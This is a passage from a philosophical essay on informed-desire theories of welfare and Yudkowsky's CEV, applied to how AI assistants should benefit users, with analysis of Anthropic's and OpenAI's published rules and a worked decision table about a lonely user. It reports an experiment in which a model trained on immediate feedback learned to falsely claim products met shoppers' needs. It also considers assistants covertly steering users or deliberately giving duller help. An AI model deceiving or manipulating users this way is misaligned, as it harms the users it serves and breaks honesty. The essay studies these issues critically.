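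*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) makes a different criticism of CEV. It objects to the assumption that people's disagreements conceal something "true and deep" that better reasoning would reveal. It extends this objection to those who treat CEV as an unreachable limit, because they still try to get closer to it. This is a serious difficulty for the argument that designers need only an estimate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a forerunner, but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and aims to support many different people and goals.

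*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the move from revealed preferences to an idealised target but adds a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because almost any set of goals depends on them. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly deception, a CEV system would deceive people, but a system with this floor would refuse. In a theory of a person's good, a fixed rule like this would raise the suspicion that something other than desire determines what is good for the person. It is less of a problem for a designer, who does not need to derive every part of the system from what people want.

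### What experiments can test

Parts of the idea can now be tested experimentally. *RLHS* (2025) compared two ways of collecting feedback for a language model that advised shoppers in a simulated marketplace. When feedback came immediately, training raised satisfaction ratings but lowered the true benefit to shoppers. The model learned to claim falsely that products met shoppers' requirements, for instance that one had 8K resolution. When feedback came after a simulation of what happened next, the benefit rose throughout training and the model disclosed the products' shortcomings.

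This is good evidence that better-informed judgements make a better target than first impressions. But a shopper who discovers that her purchase lacks a feature still wants it, so her informed self is very close to her actual self. The experiment is much more like the case of the glass of bleach than like Clara's choice between a convent and a family, where the information would change what she cared about.

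Asking only for consistency doesn't avoid these problems, because it doesn't show which of a person's answers to trust. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) points out that people often choose in cycles even though they agree that they shouldn't, and describes a procedure that prevents this by skipping any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. If a woman prefers the first of three jobs to the second, and the second to the third, the system infers that she prefers the first to the third and doesn't ask. But if she would have chosen the third over the first, her ranking depends on which two questions came first, much as Nadia's depended on the order of her lessons.

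In another experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more accurately through choices than through written instructions. Many did not realise which method served them better, and let the less accurate AI decide for them. The study tested actual preferences, but it should worry anyone who plans to let people write down how they want a system to idealise them.

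### When the system also does the informing

The idealised person in philosophical theories is usually hypothetical, so giving her information doesn't change the real one, but an AI system that talks to someone every day can change what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form their preferences partly through these conversations, the system helps to produce the signals it is supposed to follow. Testing whether a system satisfies expressed preferences then can't show whether it respects people or has shaped them to be easy to satisfy.

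*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a similar point about platforms that learn which emotional states keep people engaged. It distinguishes satisfying a preference the system induced from serving an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can still revise.

Targeting informed desire does not by itself rule out this kind of influence. A system could tell Nadia only true things, but tell her about the farm first because farmers are easy to please. If she came to prefer farming as a result, she would still be fully informed and might endorse her new preference. The designer therefore needs a rule for how the system may inform people, as well as a way to predict what they would want once informed.

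### What a designer has to decide

A philosopher can leave some questions open that a designer has to answer before the system acts, such as how far to extrapolate a person's desires. Yudkowsky measures the *distance* of a volition by how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, as with the bleach. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first. At a long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible as she is now. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life would end up. If enough learning turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it is hard to see why a system acting on the hunter-gatherer's behalf should satisfy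 the scientist's curiosity.

Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people predict badly and are too fond of interfering. He would let an AI go further, but he suggests that as the self it predicts grows more distant from the present one, "do this" should lose weight much faster than "don't do that". If there were an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, he thinks we would have little reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. If a distant version of Clara wanted the convent, a system could keep that option open without pushing her towards it. In the same essay, he became less sure that such rules belonged in the system's initial design.

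The designer also needs a rule for conflict. Yudkowsky separates *spread*, where nobody can predict what a person would want, from *muddle*, where her wishes contradict each other. In his example of muddle, someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. When there is too much of either, Yudkowsky says a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess. This is sensible for a machine about to reshape the world, but waiting can also decide the outcome. If Nadia's application to medical school is due on Friday and her assistant does nothing because her informed selves disagree, she may stay in the insurance office, which all of them ranked last.

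Finally, the designer has to decide whether anyone can overrule the result. Harsanyi thought a claim about someone's informed preferences was not usually enough to justify coercing her, but a system that acts needs a rule for what happens when the person objects. If she can always overrule it, she is protected from a mistaken model of her informed self, but the system in effect serves her actual preferences after advising her. That is enough for the woman with the bleach, who will put the glass down when the robot tells her what is in it, but it does less for an addict who ignores the advice.

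Some people, such as babies, can't object to what a system does for them. Yudkowsky worried that a system following only a six-month-old's extrapolated wishes might never lead the baby to become an ordinary human being, since nothing in the baby's mind yet aims at that. This was one of his reasons for starting from the wishes of humankind as a whole instead of each individual's. He also thought that starting with individuals would permanently fix whatever rules the programmers had chosen for how people's wishes interact.

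For CEV as a whole, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he saw a danger in giving people in the present a veto over the future. An abolitionist in 1800, shown the America of 2000, might have been glad that slavery had ended but still voted no out of disgust at marriages between black and white people.

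## Writing informed desire into the rules for an AI assistant

The companies behind AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT publish written rules for how the assistants should treat the people who use them. An assistant that drafts emails and keeps people company has far less power than the machine Yudkowsky imagined, but its developer still has to decide what it means to benefit a user. A developer who thought that a person's good is what she would want if informed might write this rule:

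> Help the user get what she would want for herself, as she is now, if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned about them without error. Judge this from the evidence you have about her. If it differs from what she asks for, tell her why and let her decide.

The rule sounds reasonable, but nearly every phrase in it requires a decision:

- "What she would want for herself" covers only her own good. Someone who wants help with a fundraising letter for a rain forest isn't trying to benefit herself, so the developer needs another rule for people's other aims, and a limit on aims that harm others.
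- "As she is now" stops the assistant from giving a beginner what only an expert would enjoy. It doesn't settle whether to serve the woman who sets an early alarm at ten in the evening or the same woman when she wants to switch it off at six.
- "The relevant facts" might be only those she would accept as soon as someone mentioned them, such as that a shop closes at five. They might also include what it is like to live a very different life.
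- "The evidence you have about her" could mean what she has just typed, everything she has told the assistant in two years, or what similar people turned out to want. More evidence allows better predictions but leaves her less privacy.
- "Let her decide" gives her actual self the last word. The developer could instead allow the assistant to refuse, delay or quietly steer her.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

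Amanda Askell wrote most of *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, who had argued in 2021 that a person's idealised selves might never agree, wrote significant parts of it. OpenAI updated its own document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Neither company states a theory of welfare, but many of their instructions fit an informed-desire theory better than the others.

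Anthropic comes closest to informed desire when it discusses reliance. It doesn't want people to depend on Claude when this isn't in their genuine interest, but it accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply provide it. If she has said she wants to become a better programmer, the same help may not be in her interest. This standard fits a limited-information theory better than a full-information one, because the actual person could do the necessary reflection in an afternoon.

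Anthropic's definition of deception also depends on what a better-informed user would consent to. It defines deceiving people as trying to give them false beliefs that they "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This rule is about how to treat people rather than what is good for them, but its test has the same structure as a full-information theory.

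OpenAI asks its models to make similar predictions but limits what they may do with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's instruction to consider how a user might respond to "relevant information, overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". If a user might later regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can raise this and help her think about it. But OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants is substituting its judgement for hers. The model must not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This is a cautious evidential use of informed desire, because the prediction only gives the model a reason to say something.

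Other instructions fit the actual-desire theory. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he then asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms that he wants an exception. If he is ordering cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask anything. He knows what cake is like, so neither wish is better informed than the other, and ChatGPT follows the later one after a brief check. Anthropic similarly lets people who only want to vent tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk.

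Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. This complaint seems to apply to the angry email example. Most people who would regret sending the email would say so the next morning, and checking takes a few seconds. The example gives a model much less guidance about a woman who is thinking of leaving her religious community and might decide either way even after a year of reflection.

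Some passages read more like an objective list. Anthropic says Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" to serve people's long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. It lists flattery, manipulation and isolation among the things people often see as corrosive, and honesty, genuine connection and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI's value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A developer could include these goods because they benefit everyone, or because nearly everyone would want them if informed.

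The two readings differ on how Claude should treat a contented hermit who has tried company and dislikes it. If connection is on an objective list, Claude should keep encouraging him to seek it. If the accumulated wisdom is only evidence of what people would want, what he says about himself should outweigh that evidence. The rule about venting suggests that Anthropic would mostly defer to the hermit, but Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations "feeling better off", which sounds more like hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for people in itself.

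Anthropic leaves open whether people discover their good or create it. It asks Claude to treat them as intelligent adults "capable of determining what is good for them". "Determining" can mean finding something out, as a doctor determines the cause of a fever, or settling it, as a judge determines a sentence. An objectivist would choose the first meaning and an actual-desire theorist the second. On a full-information theory, a person's informed self settles what is good for her, and her actual self has to find it out.

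Much of what the two companies require doesn't depend on any theory of welfare, because it concerns who gets to decide. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives even when those choices may harm them, though Claude can express concern. According to Clubic, a ChatGPT agent booking a business trip to London must first propose a framework, including a budget of at most $4,000, and may not exceed that budget even if doing so would serve the user's interests. An assistant that pursued informed desires without restriction would presumably pay $4,050 for a flight the user would obviously prefer.

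OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains this restraint by saying that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because OpenAI values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. The restraint reduces OpenAI's need for a theory of welfare but doesn't remove it. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) described cases where empowering users conflicts directly with preventing harm, such as requests for self-harm instructions. To recognise such cases, a model needs some idea of what is bad for the user that doesn't depend on what she asks for.

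### Can users' ratings show what they would endorse?

Developers already collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from an assistant's users, which are easy-to-get evidence about what people want. But people usually give these ratings before they know how the assistant's advice will turn out. In the RLHS experiment with simulated shoppers, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but made the advice worse.

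*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines disempowerment in real conversations with Claude, including distortions in people's beliefs about the world, their value judgements and their actions. For every type of disempowerment, conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of positive user ratings than the baseline.

Where a distortion had actually occurred, users still gave positive ratings more often than the baseline if it affected their picture of reality, but substantially less often if it affected their value judgements or actions.

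An informed-desire theorist could have predicted this pattern. If an assistant convinces a man of a conspiracy theory, he can't give the conversation a low rating for misleading him, because he doesn't know that it did. However, a man who sends his sister a cruel message the assistant wrote may find out within the hour that it was a mistake. If this explains the results, users' approval is least reliable about the mistakes that full information would correct.

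The study does not establish that explanation, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The flagged conversations may also have been warmer or more personal, and users may have been rewarding that. The researchers still warn that using such ratings to train models could create bad incentives. To learn what people would endorse, someone would have to show users what had happened in their conversations and ask them again weeks later.

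The answer is also harder to check here than in the shopping experiment. Researchers could measure whether a shopper got what she needed by checking, for example, whether the television had 8K resolution. They have no such specification for what a person needs when she talks to an assistant every evening because she has nobody else to talk to.

### Nightly chat or the walking group

Suppose Ruth has just moved to a new town. She is lonely and asks her assistant to chat with her every night. The assistant knows that a friendly walking group meets nearby. In 60 per cent of the idealisations of Ruth it can construct, she prefers joining the group, and in the other 40 per cent she prefers the chat. If she would prefer the group, joining is worth 10 to her and the chat is worth 4. If she would prefer the chat, the chat is worth 8 to her and joining is worth 2.

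The assistant could steer her to the group, chat with her, or tell her about both options and let her choose. Telling her lowers the payoff by 1, because it is unpleasant to hear that she might be spending her evenings badly. She then has a 90 per cent chance of picking the option her informed self prefers.

| What the assistant does | If she would prefer the group (60%) | If she would prefer the chat (40%) | Expected value |
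|---|---|---|---|
| Steers her to the group | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Chats every night | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Informs her and lets her choose | 8.4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

Informing her is the best option on these numbers. More generally, choosing rightly is worth 9.2 to her on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8), and choosing wrongly is worth 3.2 (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2). If she chooses rightly with probability *p*, informing her therefore yields:

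> 9.2*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) − 1 = 6*p* + 2.2

This is more than the 6.8 from steering when *p* is above about 77 per cent, and more than the 5.6 from simply chatting when *p* is above about 57 per cent.

Ruth may be less than 77 per cent likely to choose rightly late at night, when the assistant is already on her phone and the group doesn't meet until Thursday. Suppose everyone like her who would prefer the chat chooses it, but only half of those who would prefer the group choose the group. Together they choose rightly 70 per cent of the time, so informing them yields 6.4 and steering them is better. Ruth might give a more considered answer if the assistant raised the subject in the morning.

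But the table assumes that steering always works. If the assistant refuses to chat, Ruth can open another app. If she does so half the time, and the chat there is worth the same to her, steering yields only 6.2. Informing her is then better if she makes the right choice more than two thirds of the time.

The assistant also shouldn't keep bringing up the group. If each further reminder takes away 1 and doesn't improve her choice, two of them reduce the value of informing her from 7.6 to 5.6, the same as if the assistant had just chatted. A single question, as with the chocolate cake, seems about right here too.

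### What the 60 per cent means

These sums treat the 60 per cent as a probability, which makes sense if Ruth's informed self has one definite preference that the assistant doesn't know. Because many people send Claude similar messages, Anthropic asks it to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same one, and this exercise could help with the estimate. If 600 of them would prefer the group once informed, and nothing distinguishes Ruth from the rest, 60 per cent is a reasonable estimate for her. Learning that she once belonged to a choir and loved it should raise the figure.

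But Ruth, like Nadia, might have informed selves that disagree without any of them being mistaken, and the split would then stay at 60 to 40 however much the assistant learned. In that case she couldn't choose rightly 90 per cent of the time, because there would be no right answer. The 10 and the 8 would also come from different selves, and we would need a reason to measure them on one scale.

A theorist could stipulate that Ruth's good is the weighted average of her selves' scores, which would make the group worth exactly 6.8 to her and the chat exactly 5.6. Informing her could then never be the best option. She would get 6.8 − 1 = 5.8 if she chose the group and 4.6 if she chose the chat, and steering would beat both. The argument for informing her therefore depends on there being one answer that she is better placed to find than the assistant is.

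If there is no such answer, the developer needs another reason to let Ruth choose, such as that it is her life and nobody else has a better claim to decide. The assistant also has to be more careful about how it informs her, since its description may produce her preference instead of revealing it. Anthropic helps by forbidding Claude to mislead people through framing or selective emphasis, even if every statement is true. But it lets Claude choose its emphasis out of kindness. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't say that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight. This is sensible when talking to a grieving person, but a kind description of the group and a kind description of the chat might lead Ruth to different choices, and neither would be deceptive.

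### Stated wishes, objective lists and paternalism

A rule based on stated wishes would give Ruth her nightly chat. This is the easiest rule to follow and to check, since it requires no model of her informed self. Its weakness is that she may never have heard of the walking group.

The developer could fix this by adding a duty to mention useful facts. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to volunteer information it reasonably concludes the user would want. An assistant that told Ruth about the group and then did what she asked would behave as the informed-desire rule requires. But it would still need to predict which facts mattered to her, because it can't tell her everything. A wish-based rule with this addition therefore still relies on informed desire to decide what to tell the user, even though the assistant then acts on her actual desires.

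Even then, the assistant may have to infer what she wants from old remarks. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from the new Spec in which a user is comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user these assumptions and allows corrections. Ruth's assistant could do the same by saying that it is mentioning the group because she used to enjoy her choir.

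An objective-list rule would change the numbers in the table. If friendship is good for people whatever they want, the developer might value the group at 9 and the chat at 3 for everyone. The assistant could recommend the group without learning anything about Ruth. This is convenient for a developer with millions of users, but it disregards the 40 per cent who would prefer the chat even if they knew what the group was like. An objectivist can reply that these people are missing something good. If she also put autonomy on the list, the assistant would have to weigh Ruth's friendships against her freedom to choose how she spends her evenings.

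What is good for Ruth is a separate question from who may impose it on her. Either kind of theory can therefore be used paternalistically, meaning to interfere with people's choices for their own good, though objective lists are the ones with that reputation. A developer who believed in informed desire could tell the assistant to refuse to chat until Ruth joined the group, while one who believed in an objective list could tell it to mention the group once and then chat.

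Informed desire can even make paternalism harder to notice. An assistant that steers Ruth because friendship is on a list is plainly acting against her wishes. One that steers her by a model of her informed self can claim to be giving her what she really wants, and can treat her protests as proof that she isn't informed yet. OpenAI's warning about models that privately decide what people want applies to this case. Anthropic also forbids Claude to deliberately give worse help while implying that it is doing its best, so Claude couldn't make the evening chats a little duller each week to get Ruth out of the house.

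However, a developer who takes informed desire seriously has a reason to count Ruth's refusal as evidence, and it is the best evidence the assistant has. Suppose she hears about the group, thinks it over and still wants the chat. If she chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, the probability that her informed self prefers the group falls from 60 per cent to about 14 per cent. Steering her to the group would now yield about 3.1, against 7.4 for the chat.

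This argument weakens as people's choices become less reliable. If Ruth were so depressed that she chose rightly only half the time, her refusal would leave the probability at 60 per cent, and steering would still look better. People in serious danger may choose just as unreliably, and for some cases the developers rely on fixed rules instead of predictions about the individual. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the company running the app has told it not to discuss the subject.
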